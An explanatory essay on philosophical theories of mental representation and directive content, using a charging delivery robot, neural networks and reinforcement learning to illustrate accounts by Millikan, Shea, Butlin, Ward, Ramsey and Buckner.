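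In 2020, the philosopher M. Bauer argued instead that the reasons for believing in pushmi-pullyu representations don't depend on any theory of content. Simple organisms adjust their behaviour to their surroundings without inference, and we need a way to describe the states that let them do it. If Millikan's theory can't accommodate such states, that is a problem for the theory. But Bauer also thought that these representations explain little or nothing about signalling in complex animals or about human thought and language, and that they are at best borderline cases of representation.

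Bauer's restriction is reasonable for the human cases, but it gives Millikan's idea a smaller role and raises the question of whether something that permits no inference should count as a representation.

### Shea's criteria

Shea's own theory doesn't rely on dedicated consumers, so it needs another way to distinguish descriptive from directive representations. The theory starts from *task functions*, which are outcomes that a system reliably produces in a range of circumstances and that evolution, learning, survival or design has stabilized. Internal states help to explain how the system achieves these outcomes because they correlate with conditions in the world. A correlation fixes content only if it directly helps to explain how the system achieves the outcomes, and not if the condition merely accompanies another condition that explains it.

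Shea's chapter on the distinction defines the two kinds of content for a state R that correlates with a condition C in this way:

- R has the directive content "produce C" if R's producing C is part of the explanation of how the system performs its task functions.
- R has the descriptive content "C obtains" if C's obtaining when R occurs is part of that explanation, in a way that does not depend on R's producing C.

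Without the final qualification, every successful instruction would also be a description. A state that leads an animal to get sugar makes getting sugar more likely, and getting sugar helps explain why the animal has the state. But that alone shouldn't make the state a prediction.

Some instructions also work as descriptions. When the brain sends a command to raise the right arm, it also tenses muscles in the legs and trunk to keep the body balanced, before the senses can detect that the arm has moved. These adjustments help only if the arm is about to go up. They would work just as well if the state that prompted them had detected a rising arm instead of causing one. The command therefore has both the directive content "raise the arm" and the descriptive content "the arm will soon go up".

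Other states have only one kind of content. In one experiment, monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of a display, depending on a cue. Shea argues that some activity in the prefrontal cortex described the colour and motion, while other activity described which of them mattered. On his account, the combined result directed the animal to choose left or right. So even a fairly simple process can keep descriptions and instructions separate.

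Shea's definitions don't require an instruction to be flexible. Carolyn Price held that a state has directive content only if it can achieve its result through a range of behaviours, and Ward has since used a similar idea to say which directive states are representations. On Price's view, a command for one fixed movement may have no directive content. Shea objects that this leaves an important part of the explanation of behaviour without content. Shea also doesn't require the system to notice when it has reached its goal, although such checks make a system more sophisticated.

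On these definitions, the robot's battery variable is a pushmi-pullyu representation. The robot's task function is to get to the dock before its battery runs flat, which it can do from different parts of the building and by different routes. The variable helps by sending the robot to the dock, so it has the directive content "go to the dock". It also helps because the charge is low when the variable comes on, and the variable doesn't cause the low charge, so it has the descriptive content that the charge is running low, much as it does on Millikan's theory.

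If the dispatcher's computer also reads the variable and gives the robot's next parcels to another robot, it uses the variable the way the balancing muscles use the arm command. This works only if the robot is about to leave for its dock, so the variable also describes where the robot will be. A locked door would then both leave the instruction unsatisfied and make the description false.

### An instruction or a report of value

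In *Directive Content*, Butlin (2021) raises the possibility that a state that leads to an action may describe the action as having a certain value, rather than instruct its consumer to perform it. On this reading, the battery variable would mean that docking is now worth more than delivering. The robot would drive to its dock on either reading.

Butlin contrasts a Liberal View of directive content, which might seem the default, with a Strict View. Butlin argues that the Liberal View has weaker support than it first appears to, and that there is much to be said for the Strict View. Shea's definition of directive content looks fairly liberal, because it requires only that producing an outcome helps to explain the system's success. By that standard, the battery variable has directive content.

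On a stricter standard, there must be some reason to interpret the variable as "go to the dock" rather than "docking is now worth more". One reasonable basis is how the route planner uses the variable. The original planner suspends deliveries whenever the variable is on, however urgent the parcel, and doesn't compare docking with anything else. There is therefore little reason to say that it receives a report about value and then makes a choice. The variable could count as an instruction even on a fairly strict standard, and this verdict would match Shea's.

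The case would be different if the planner received a score for docking and a score for each delivery, and chose the action with the highest score. On Shea's definitions, the docking score is better understood as a description of value, and the instruction comes only when the planner has compared the scores. The docking score performs its function by matching how much the robot would gain from docking, and it does this equally well when a delivery scores higher and the robot stays away. A liberal enough standard might count the score as an instruction too, since it sometimes sends the robot to the dock, but the first reading seems right because a low docking score is not a failed instruction to dock.

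## When a state is a representation and when it is only a cause, 2007–2026

Asking whether a docking score describes a value or gives an instruction assumes that the score represents something. William Ramsey began to question such assumptions as a graduate student in the mid-1980s in San Diego, where researchers were developing connectionist models, the forerunners of today's neural networks. He kept asking how the nodes in these models functioned as representations, and people often shrugged and replied, "what else could they be doing?"

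### The job description challenge

Ramsey (2007) argued in *Representation Reconsidered* that anyone who calls a state a representation has to explain how it serves as one in a physical or computational system. A theory of content does not meet this requirement, known as the job description challenge, because it assumes that the state is a representation.

Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, finds three conditions in Ramsey's challenge that a state must meet to count as a representation. The state must be capable of having underived content, it must interact causally with other states, and its content must make a difference to how the system works or to our best explanation of how it works. Most of Ramsey's argument depends on the last condition. If we can explain everything a state does without mentioning its content, we have no reason to think it is more than a cause.

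Ramsey's main target was the *receptor notion*, on which a state represents whatever reliably activates it. As *Representation Re-construed* (Akagi 2018) summarizes the argument, scientists rely on this notion when they attribute representations to edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, fly-detecting cells in frogs and the mechanism with which a Venus flytrap detects its prey. But pulling a gun's trigger also reliably moves the firing pin, and the pin doesn't represent the trigger. Dretske's further requirement, that the state must have the function of responding in this way, doesn't exclude the pin, since gunmakers put it there for that purpose. Ramsey concluded that receptors are only relays, or "causal mediators".

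Ramsey accepted some internal representations. Classical AI programs often solve a problem by building a model of it, and we can't understand why working on the model produces the right answer unless its parts stand for parts of the problem. The last chapter of the book compares imaginary cars that have to follow an S-shaped track. In one car, a rod pushed inwards turns the steering wheel the opposite way. In another, a rudder slides along a groove and the front wheels turn with it. The groove functions as a map, while the rod is only a receptor.

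Sprevak objected that neuroscientists also explain success by attributing internal models, so the exception Ramsey made for classical programs covers much of what his book rejects. A cell that fires at edges may be only a relay when considered alone, but it can still count as a representation if it belongs to a wider model that the animal uses to deal with edges. This seems right, and it means we can't tell whether a state is a representation only from what triggers it.

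### The spark and the hormone

On consumer-based accounts, whether a state is a representation depends partly on its effects. Millikan requires a representation to have a producer and a consumer. This rules out clouds as representations of rain, because nothing has the function of producing clouds when rain is coming. It also rules out biceps contractions, because the bones of the forearm don't have the function of behaving differently when the muscle pulls them. But in 2018 Patrick Butlin argued that the requirement is still too easy to meet. Philosophers call this the *liberality problem*.

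Pulling a flintlock pistol's trigger makes a flint strike steel, and the spark ignites the powder. The flint and steel have the function of producing a spark when someone pulls the trigger, and the powder has the function of exploding when a spark touches it. The spark therefore has a producer and a consumer, yet it would be very odd to say that it informs the powder about the trigger or orders the powder to explode.

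Butlin's biological example, the hormone vasopressin, comes from Peter Schulte. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the brain's hypothalamus releases vasopressin, and the kidneys respond by returning more water to the blood. For the sake of argument, Butlin assumes that only one kind of stimulus causes the release, and that only vasopressin makes the kidneys respond this way.

These cases sound odd, but the argument also rests on how little talk of representation adds to the explanation. We could explain how the kidneys keep the blood at a healthy concentration by saying that vasopressin represents high concentration. It would be just as informative to say that high concentration causes the release of vasopressin and that the hormone has this function. Butlin allows that there may be very simple representations for which talk of content adds little. But if a theory includes many such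 cases, we have a reason to look for a narrower class whose members have more in common.

Tyler Burge had made a similar complaint in 2010 about every theory that tries to define representation by functions and correlations. Such theories attribute representations to plants and bacteria, and Burge argued that these attributions explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that Millikan's theory arguably implies that all living things have representations.

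In *Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga defends the view that genuine representations include activity in the retina's ganglion cells and the states underlying simple animals' innate responses. Artiga thinks Burge begs the question by assuming that attributing representations in such cases explains nothing. Schulte replied in *Challenging Liberal Representationalism* that Artiga had mainly answered an argument from explanatory exclusion, roughly that a causal explanation leaves no room for a representational one. Schulte thinks the more serious challenge is to show what a representational explanation of a simple organism achieves. Artiga is right that a good theory can overrule our intuitions about hormones. But liberals still need to say what we learn about the kidneys by attributing content to vasopressin, and the example suggests that we learn very little.

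### Constancy on the input side

Burge used *perceptual constancy* to separate representations from other states. When a friend walks away, the image on your retina shrinks, but your friend doesn't seem to shrink. The visual system represents the same size despite large changes in the light reaching the eye. Burge thought this capacity roughly marks the difference between perceiving the world and merely registering stimulation. He held that representation is a basic psychological kind that we can't define in simpler terms, and he did not offer constancy as a definition.

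Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, argued that a teleosemantic theory can use Burge's insight without giving up on a definition. Kim Sterelny had made a similar suggestion in 1995. Under Schulte's proposal, the producer of a representation must have the function of making it when some condition holds in the surroundings, and must be able to detect that condition through several different kinds of sensory stimulation.

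Piping plovers put on a distraction display when they see a predator. We could explain one display by describing the exact pattern of light that reached the bird's eye. If we say that the plover saw a predator, we also imply that it would have put on the display if the predator had come from the other side or stood in the shade. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call this a *robust-process explanation*, because it identifies something that would have led to the same result by many routes. On Butlin's assumptions about vasopressin, the hormone has only one route, so describing it as a representation of high concentration doesn't provide a robust-process explanation.

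Butlin accepts that constancy may be enough to make a state a representation, but denies that it is necessary. A honeybee that smells a familiar flower in the hive may fly to a place where those flowers grow. We can assume that only one kind of stimulus, a particular mixture of chemicals at the antennae, produces the bee's internal state, so the state fails the constancy test. But the flight also depends on the bee's memory of where the plants are, and learning from rewards can change it. The scent alone doesn't explain why the bee flew where it did, so calling the state a representation of the scent correctly implies that the bee combined information about the scent with other information.

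Burge might deny that the bee represents the scent, since he thinks that states of smell usually aren't representations. That answer is hard to accept, because animals need constancy mechanisms for things that are difficult to detect, and how difficult something is to detect has little to do with how cleverly an animal can use it.

### The active consumer

The bee can fly to the chrysanthemums without smelling them in the hive, so one process produces the flight and another matches it to the circumstances. With vasopressin, a single process both produces the kidneys' behaviour and matches it to the state of the blood. Butlin takes this to be the important difference. A representation has an *active* consumer, which registers it and responds to it, whereas vasopressin merely acts on the kidneys.

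"Active" is a metaphor that needs a definition, and Butlin considers three. One of them, the *one-many condition*, requires that the consumer can behave in more than one way when the representation occurs. This flexibility must be part of the consumer's function, because almost any biological system can behave differently when it malfunctions.

Butlin's counterexample uses silk trees (the genus *Albizia*), which fold their leaves at night. Each leaf has a joint at its base called the pulvinus. Two chemicals, the leaf-opening and leaf-closing factors, act on potassium channels in the joint's cells. Potassium flows in or out, water follows it, and the cells swell or shrink, moving the leaf. Suppose the tree could also make a substance that blocked the effect of the leaf-closing factor. High levels of that factor would then close the leaf on some occasions and not on others, and both results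 would be part of the joint's function. The tree would meet the one-many condition, but its joint would be no more active than before.

The *many-one condition* requires that the consumer can also produce the same behaviour in response to something else. This looks more promising, because it suggests that the behaviour doesn't depend on the representation. But suppose that a second organ detected concentrated blood and released a second hormone with the same effect on the kidneys. Vasopressin would then meet the condition, although it would work exactly as it does now. (Doctors already give patients synthetic versions of vasopressin that have this effect.)

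Butlin prefers the *separate mechanisms condition*, which in slightly simplified form is:

One mechanism is the narrowest whose function is to behave differently when the representation occurs. A separate mechanism is the narrowest that generates at least one of the behaviours the representation causes.

Here, a mechanism is an organized set of parts with a function. Two mechanisms are separate if neither is part of the other, though they may share parts.

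The leaf-opening factor fails this test. The narrowest mechanism that responds to it is the array of potassium channels, and the narrowest mechanism that opens the leaf is the whole joint, since the swelling of one cell doesn't open the leaf. The channels are part of the joint, so the two mechanisms aren't separate. Vasopressin probably fails for the same reason.

Ants pass the test. In some species, an ant that detects an alarm chemical rushes towards its source. This response is as stereotyped as the tree's, but one mechanism detects the chemical and another turns the ant and moves its legs. The main evidence for separate mechanisms is that ants turn and run on many other occasions. We can therefore explain how an ant runs without mentioning the chemical, and separately explain how its running comes to match the danger. Talk of content suits the second explanation, because a representation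 is usually about the condition that matters for success.

Butlin suggests that the condition might be sufficient for representation, but doesn't claim that it is necessary. Perhaps only states with an active consumer are representations, or perhaps states that constancy mechanisms produce also count.

### Looking for the consumer in a brain

Rosa Cao in 2012 and Peter Godfrey-Smith in 2013 doubted that the model of a producer sending a representation to a consumer fits brains well. An ant that releases an alarm chemical is clearly distinct from the ant that smells it, but producers and consumers are much harder to separate inside a brain. The same neural system often seems to produce a state and to use it, and much of the processing consists of representations affecting one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls this a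 basic problem that philosophers neglected until recently.

Butlin's condition avoids part of the problem because it doesn't require a single consumer that is distinct from the producer. In the bee, the motor system only needs to be separate from whatever registers the scent. But the condition still requires us to identify the behaviour that a state causes, and there may be several candidates inside a brain.

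Butlin's example is the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead where activity can represent how rewarding a possible outcome would be. The brain combines these *outcome values* with information about which actions lead to which outcomes to calculate a value for each action. The motor system then carries out the action with the highest value.

Outcome values may fail the test if the behaviour they cause is the calculation of action values, because the system that responds to them also does the calculating and has no separate part that generates the result. They pass if the behaviour is what the whole animal does, such as reaching for a piece of fruit, because mainly prefrontal areas select the action, while the motor cortex, cerebellum, nerves and muscles carry it out.

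Butlin thinks the second description gains some support from fitting the separate mechanisms condition, which works well elsewhere, but recognizes that this support is modest. The second description also has a problem. If we always take the behaviour to be the animal's movements, almost any state that affects action from outside the motor system will meet the condition, including states that Ramsey would call relays.

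Other philosophers respond to Cao and Godfrey-Smith by changing the framework. Artiga has suggested that the sender-receiver model can apply to complex brains if we use newer work in evolutionary game theory. Shea's theory does not require dedicated consumers, but it still assumes that we can assign contents to particular parts of a brain. In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Burnston is sceptical of this assumption too, and calls it "algorithmic homuncularism".

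A trained neural network raises the same difficulty in a simpler form. Each middle layer is a consumer of the layer before it and a producer for the next. If the behaviour is the next layer's activation, a single operation both registers the input and generates the output. If the behaviour is the movement of a wheeled robot that the network controls, the network is separate from the wheels, and every unit that influences them would pass the test.

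### One outcome, many behaviours

Ward poses the job description challenge for directive states, which shape what a system does, whether or not they represent anything. Ramsey was concerned about receptors, which respond reliably to a stimulus. The directive counterparts of receptors are *triggers*, which reliably bring about a specific behaviour. The heart's pumping is one example. Another is the firing of a motoneuron in the spinal cord, which makes the muscle it serves contract but is not a command to contract.

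Ward asks what we gain by attributing content to a directive state, in order to find what distinguishes representations from triggers. Part of the premotor cortex is active when a monkey grasps something. This same state of activity can lead to different finger combinations and arm paths, depending on where the hand starts and whether the object is slippery or awkwardly shaped. We can explain why the monkey succeeds in all these cases by saying that the state represents grasping. Similarly, someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden.

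On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and can do so through different behaviours. Philosophers call this independence from any one behaviour *decouplability*. A grasping state that in fact always produced the same movement would still qualify if it would have produced another movement after the loss of a finger.

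"Specific" means roughly that small changes in the state lead to small changes in the outcome. Without this requirement, the cerebellar states that keep a person balanced would represent throwing a ball, because throwing well requires balance.

This account closely parallels constancy, because in both cases the representation helps to keep something the same while other things vary. On Burge's view, many kinds of stimulation lead to one perceptual state, and on Ward's, one directive state leads to a constant outcome through many kinds of behaviour.

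Ward notes the similarity to the one-many condition that Butlin rejected. But Butlin's silk tree isn't a counterexample to Ward's account. With the imaginary blocking substance, high levels of leaf-closing factor would lead to different outcomes, either a closed leaf or an open one. Ward requires different ways of reaching the same outcome, which is much harder to achieve by adding one more chemical.

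Carolyn Price's work suggests a different kind of decouplability, in which the same movement serves different functions on different occasions. Ward objects that a bacterium's flagellum may take it towards food, towards light or out of danger, and we can't infer from this alone whether the bacterium contains any representations. If we also required a different internal state to prompt the movement on each occasion, an animal whose navigation system only ever took it back to its birthplace could not represent that goal, even if the system made it swim in water and fly in air. Ward's view seems better here, because the animal's ability to get home by swimming or flying is just what attributing a goal to it helps to explain.

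### How finely to divide behaviour

The obvious objection is that nearly everything can be done in more than one way if described in enough detail. A motoneuron meets its muscle at several points and might make it contract by releasing its chemical signal at some of them or at others. A heart can pump blood at 80 beats a minute or at 90. If these count as different behaviours, triggers are representations after all. The constancy test faces the same objection, since viewing an object from one millimetre further away slightly changes the stimulus.

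One of the two replies Ward sketches is that the purpose of an explanation determines how finely to divide behaviour. Physiologists rarely care at which points the motoneuron released its signal, so they have no reason to count releases at different points as different behaviours. Ward admits that a state might then be a representation in one explanation and not in another. That is awkward for anyone who wants an account of underived content, because whether a state has content would depend partly on what researchers want to explain.

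The other reply is that two behaviours differ only if a consumer system treats them differently. This would make the answer a fact about the system, and it fits well with consumer-based theories. But the reply needs an explanation of what it is for a consumer to treat behaviours differently, and Ward concedes that this explanation might be circular or only move the problem elsewhere.

### Why a tight link can seem to make a directive

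Lewis and Huttegger associated directive signals with receivers that always act in the same way. Ward denies that a state that can only produce one behaviour is a directive representation. These views mostly answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Philosophers who study signalling games assume that a signal has content and ask whether it describes or directs. Ward asks whether there is any content to classify. If a tight link to behaviour were enough for directive content, the heart's beating would count as a directive to the blood.

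The views also agree more than they seem to if we describe behaviour at the right level. A vervet monkey that hears the leopard call always climbs a tree, but which tree and how it gets there depend on where it is standing. The call therefore has a fixed connection with the outcome but a flexible one with the monkey's movements. Ward says that if signalling theorists mean the connection with the outcome, their view is close to a teleosemantic version of Ward's own.

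Ward accepts that the account would overturn many claims in neuroscience, where researchers often describe states as motor commands or goals without showing that those states can produce flexible behaviour. Ward sees this as an advantage, because scientists use the word "represent" loosely and without clear criteria.

### Evidence that something consumes the state

Neuroscientists usually support a claim about representation by showing that neurons respond reliably to a stimulus. *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) uses Shannon's information theory to give a more formal account of such evidence. In 2026 John Krakauer and William Ramsey argued that this account overstates what we gain by positing representations. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary, they hold that treating neural states as causal mediators would explain and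 predict as much. They want a higher standard of evidence, based, for example, on how higher-level computations consume the neural state.

*Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*, a preprint that criticizes the same account, accepts that cognitive representations exist at higher levels of analysis but finds no compelling evidence that neural states and structures serve as representations. Krakauer elsewhere reserves the notion of representation for overt, deliberate thought, such as contemplating black holes or imagining Narnia. On this view, an arctic fox does not need to think about what ice is in order to survive.

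Scientists often posit things they haven't observed to explain what they have observed. In reply to this debate, Kenneth Aizawa argued that they can justify neural representations in the same way. This is a fair point about how science works, but scientists still need to show that a representation would explain the behaviour better than a relay would.

Krakauer and Ramsey seem right to demand evidence of consumption, since the robot's thermometer cell responds reliably to a stimulus even though nothing reads it. Researchers who intervene on a brain or a neural network have to show *how* later parts of the system use a state as well as whether they respond to it, because a firing pin affects whether a gun goes off but doesn't represent anything.

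### An illustration: a relay, an output unit and the charging robot

None of these philosophers discussed the devices below, so the answers in the table are extrapolated from their tests. The relay is a switch in an electric fan's circuit. Pressing a button sends a small current through a coil, which pulls a contact shut and lets a larger current run the motor. The output units belong to a neural network that has replaced the delivery robot's program.

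| State | Several kinds of stimulation can produce it | One mechanism registers it and a separate one generates the behaviour | It can bring about one outcome through different behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current in the relay's coil | No | Yes | No |
| Output unit for "turn the left wheel five degrees" | Depends on the network's inputs | Yes | No |
| Output unit for "go to the dock" | Depends on the network's inputs | Yes | Yes |
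| The robot's battery variable | No | Yes | Yes |

The relay passes Butlin's test because it responds to the current in the coil, the motor and blades move the air, and neither is part of the other. The same is true of the flintlock pistol at the step before the spark. The trigger's movement acts on the flint and steel, which are separate from the powder and barrel that fire the ball. If the condition is meant to be sufficient for representation, these look like counterexamples. Butlin could perhaps require the mechanism generating the behaviour to serve other purposes too, as an ant's legs do. That would exclude the pistol and the fan, but not a motor that several relays could start for different reasons.

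The output units show why the one-many condition is too weak. Suppose that the program chooses action *a* with probability

P(a) = exp(zₐ) / Σ exp(z_b),

where zₐ is the activation of the unit for *a* and the sum covers all the available actions. If the unit for turning left has activation 2 and the only alternative has activation 0, the robot turns left with a probability of about 88%. If the alternative has activation 4, the probability falls to about 12%. The same activation can therefore lead to different behaviours, and the program is supposed to work this way, but this shows only that the units compete.

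On Ward's account, the wheel unit is a trigger, much like a motoneuron. The docking unit can be a representation if the program passes its command to a navigation system that finds a route from wherever the robot is. The two units might be exactly alike inside the network, with the same number of connections and range of activation. The only relevant difference would be what the rest of the robot does with their output.

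The battery variable fails the constancy test because only a low voltage reading can switch it on. It would pass if the comparator could also detect a low charge from the distance driven or the time since the last docking. It passes Butlin's test more convincingly than the relay, because the motors that take the robot to the dock also take it on deliveries. Ramsey would probably still call it a relay, since we can describe everything it does by following the signal from the sensor to the wheels.

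The variable easily meets one half of Ward's definition, because it can bring the robot to the dock from different places and by different routes. The requirement of a specific causal contribution is harder to apply. The variable is a single bit, so it can't change by small amounts to produce small changes in the outcome. But it contributes only to docking, so its effect is more specific than that of the states that keep a person balanced. A memory cell that stored the robot's next destination would fit the definition better. Changing its value from the dock to bay four would change where the robot ended up, and the robot could reach either place by several routes.

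## Functions acquired through training, 2012–2026

On a consumer-based account, most states in a trained neural network can have underived content only if their functions come from training. An engineer gave the charging robot's parts their functions by designing them, but nobody chose the activations in the network's middle layers. Natural selection gave the frog's eye its functions, but the network has no ancestors whose survival depended on its activations.

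### Task functions

Shea's theory allows for functions acquired through training, because learning can stabilize an outcome and so make it a task function, just as evolution, design or an organism's survival can. The outcome must also be *robust*, meaning the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and under a range of external conditions that could affect its success.

Robustness excludes the firing pin of a gun, which passes on the trigger's movement in only one way. It also excludes a ball that shakes itself and so ends up at the bottom of a crater wherever it starts, because the ball doesn't respond to anything.

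Shea lists particular kinds of stabilization because a more general definition would count too many effects as functions. In Christopher Boorse's example, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Learning can create functions that evolution would not. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres acquires a new task function, although pressing the lever doesn't feed it or help it breed.

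Shea illustrates the theory with a device that moves along a line. Suppose that the line is 10 metres long, with a charger at the 7-metre mark. A sensor sets a quantity p according to the device's position, a second quantity t is a stored number, and the device calculates

d = t − p.

The wheels turn forwards when d is positive, turn backwards when it is negative, and stop when it is 0. At first t changes at random, so the device stops in one arbitrary place after another. When it happens to stop at the charger, the charge fixes t at 7. From then on, the device reaches the charger from anywhere on the line, even after someone pushes it away. For example, at the 2-metre mark d is 5 and the device moves forwards, and at the 9-metre mark d is −2 and it moves back.

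Reaching the charger is now a task function, because the device does so robustly and learning has stabilized the outcome. (Shea's accidental device that recharges without learning doesn't strictly fit the definition, which counts persistence only for organisms.)

The correlations that directly explain the device's success give the three quantities their content. For Shea, p represents the device's position, t the charger's location, and d the remaining distance. If a lamp stands at one end of the line, p also correlates with the brightness of the light. But brightness helps explain how the device reaches the charger only if we add that brightness varies with position, so p doesn't represent brightness. By the same reasoning, the frog's visual state represents food.

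If the sensor slips and reads 2 metres too low, the device stops at the 9-metre mark, where p is 7, and misses its charge because p misrepresents its position. Replying to critics, Shea gives delusions as a human example of the same pattern, since patients' lives go badly partly because they radically misrepresent the world. The content of the stored number remains somewhat indeterminate. It could represent the location of a charger or of something worth reaching, and Shea accepts that nothing in such a simple device decides between them.

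In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which activations serve as p, t and d. Shea describes how neuroscientists approach a similar problem. They list the algorithms that could produce a person's choices, then look for brain areas whose activity varies from trial to trial with the quantities each algorithm would have to calculate.

### Chance duplicates and copied weights

A replica assembled by lightning has no history, so on Shea's theory, as on Millikan's, its states at first represent nothing. Shea defends this with two imaginary macaques that form by chance in a swamp. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. Shea holds that at the moment of creation there is no real sense in which either monkey is right or wrong, even though we are inclined to say that the second is missing the grape. The first monkey's states begin to have content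 once grapes have fed it and reinforced its way of reaching.

This view is easier to accept than the claim that a replica would need its own evolutionary history, because a replica that can learn soon acquires functions. But it implies that two physically identical animals can briefly differ in whether they represent anything.

Engineers often copy networks. Suppose an engineer copies the first device's stored number into a second device, which has never learned anything. Shea's definitions suggest two ways for the second device to have functions. The engineer may intend it to reach the charger, which gives it derived content. Or both devices may belong to a *lineage*, as honeybees do. If engineers copy the number because it works, past success at reaching the charger explains why the second device has the number, much as past success at finding nectar explains why there are bees that respond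 to dances.

A backup program might also copy the number automatically, whether or not it worked. The copied number is still 7 because stopping there once led to a charge, and that seems enough to give it content. It would be odd if the content depended on why the backup was run. On this view, a copy in a building where the charger is at the 3-metre mark misrepresents the charger's location. A device that had the same number by chance would make the same useless trip to the 7-metre mark without misrepresenting anything.

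### Content that depends on future learning

Cameron Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2021) defines a state's content by the system's future learning. On this theory, a state represents the property that it is systematically likely to indicate better, in a given environment, if error-correcting learning revises it.

Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and said, "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been better at telling cats from tigers, so no earlier period of accurate use could fix what she meant. But she was very likely to learn the difference, so Buckner concludes that her concept already meant *cat* and that she had made a mistake.

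The theory would be circular if the learner had to know the right content to detect an error. Buckner replies that the learner only compares its predictions with what it perceives next. If it mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck, it expects quacking and feathers and doesn't find them. It then gives more weight to quacking, for instance, and less to the features that ducks share with decoys. Over many corrections, the state comes to track ducks more closely, although no correction requires the learner to know what the state will end up tracking.

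A frog that never stops snapping at pellets has no contents of this kind, but ravens are better candidates. In one experiment, ravens learned to steal food after watching through a peephole as someone hid it. Later they guarded their own food when the peephole was open, although they could see no competitor. Buckner argues that researchers could predict this behavior by assuming that the ravens represent *seeing*, but not by assuming that they represent the direction of another bird's gaze, because no gaze was visible.

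Shea objects to defining functions by future outcomes because almost any outcome would become stable in some circumstances, and because a future benefit can't explain why a system behaves as it does now. Buckner's theory partly avoids both objections, because it relies on the most likely course of learning in a particular environment and on a learning mechanism that already exists.

Buckner's theory has more trouble with artificial systems, whose learning engineers can switch off. Suppose two fruit-picking robots have the same past and identical networks, and each has an internal state that responds to anything red. If one robot will keep learning among plastic labels and unripe red fruit, its state may already mean "ripe fruit" on this theory. If engineers freeze the other's weights, its state can't mean this. Content then depends too much on the engineers' plans. The theory also requires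 the learning to be *properly functioning*, which is hard to define without appealing to history or design.

### Why reinforcement learning might give a system goals

Training can give a network functions without making it an agent. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) starts from Dretske's view that behaviour counts as action if the system has learned to produce it in response to an internal state because that state correlates with something in the environment. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition.

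AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories by supervised learning. Some pattern of activation came to cause the answer "panda" because it correlated with pictures of pandas. Butlin thinks AlexNet has the function of classifying images, as a heart has the function of pumping blood, but has no goals.

Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning in 2015. DQN received the screen pixels and the score, but nobody told it which move was correct. Unlike AlexNet's answers, its moves changed what it saw next. A move could earn no points and still be necessary to reach a position from which DQN could score highly. DQN's learning rule raised its estimate of such a move's value because of the position it led to.

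Butlin calls behaviour *instrumental* if a system produces it because it contributes to success over a whole episode. On Butlin's account, an entity is an agent if and only if:

- it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning;
- that process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and has the function of increasing some kind of feedback over an episode.

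A robot that follows a programmed route through a maze is not an agent, because it hasn't learned. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent either, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. The second exclusion is harder to accept, because the program does choose its outputs for their effects, even though those effects are immediate.

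### Systems trained both ways

Engineers can use supervised learning to train a second network to copy a reinforcement learner's policy. The two might behave identically, but Butlin holds that only the reinforcement learner is an agent. The copy's training compares each output with the correct one, regardless of what the output leads to.

Systems that do the same things can differ in what counts as a mistake, depending on how they were trained. Suppose a network learns to copy an operator who always takes a wrong turning at one junction. By the standard of its training, the network is right to take that turning too, even if the robot's battery runs out on the way. A reinforcement learner that took the same turning would have failed by the standard of its own training.

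The difference may also affect content. In a reinforcement learner, a state that tracks low charge influences behaviour because that influence led to successful trips to the dock. In the network that copies an operator, the state influences behaviour because doing so made the network's choices match the operator's. On Shea's theory, reaching the dock may be a task function for this network only because engineers intended it, and any underived content might concern what the operator would do.

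Butlin holds that reinforcement learners become agents gradually, as learning explains more of their behaviour, and that they remain agents after engineers freeze their weights. An exact copy of such a network should probably count as an agent too. Its weights come from learning that was sensitive to consequences, unlike those of the operator's imitator, even though that learning happened on another machine.

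Other systems combine the two kinds of training. A robot might copy an operator for a month and then undergo reinforcement learning that leaves its policy unchanged. The rewards would still help to explain its behaviour, because the training would have changed the policy if another route had earned more. Alternatively, engineers might have the robot try many routes, then use supervised learning to train it to copy only the trips that ended at the dock. Each weight adjustment is supervised, but the process as a whole favours actions because of where they led. It seems to meet Butlin's definition, so the algorithm that adjusts the weights doesn't determine whether a system is an agent.

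For similar reasons, Butlin denies that language models trained only to predict text are agents, though developers often also fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning.

The table below extends these accounts to a delivery robot. In the first three rows and the last, the robot's network can learn, or once learned, both from rewards and by predicting what its camera will show next.

| How the robot got its network | Shea: is docking a task function, leaving design aside? | Buckner: does it have forward-looking content? | Butlin: is it an agent? |
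|---|---|---|---|
| By trial and error, and it is still learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By trial and error, before engineers froze its weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Engineers copied the frozen weights because they worked | Yes, as part of a lineage | No | Probably |
| By learning to copy an operator, before engineers froze its weights | Doubtful | No | No |
| A storm assembled it, and it can learn | Not yet | Yes, if "properly functioning" doesn't require a history | Not yet |

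### What an error signal is about

Many reinforcement learners store a *value* V(s) for each situation s, which estimates the total reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. When the learner moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r, it calculates the *temporal-difference error*:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

It then adds a fraction of δ to V(s). Suppose a robot travels from a junction to a doorway and then to its dock, where it receives a reward of 1 and the trip ends. Let γ be 0.9 and the fraction one half, and let all values start at 0.

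| Trip | Error on reaching the doorway | New value of the junction | Error on docking | New value of the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

Reaching the doorway earns no reward, but the junction gains value on the second trip because the doorway now has value. After many trips, the values settle at 0.9 for the junction and 1 for the doorway, and the errors shrink to 0. If the dock then loses power and the robot gets no reward, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

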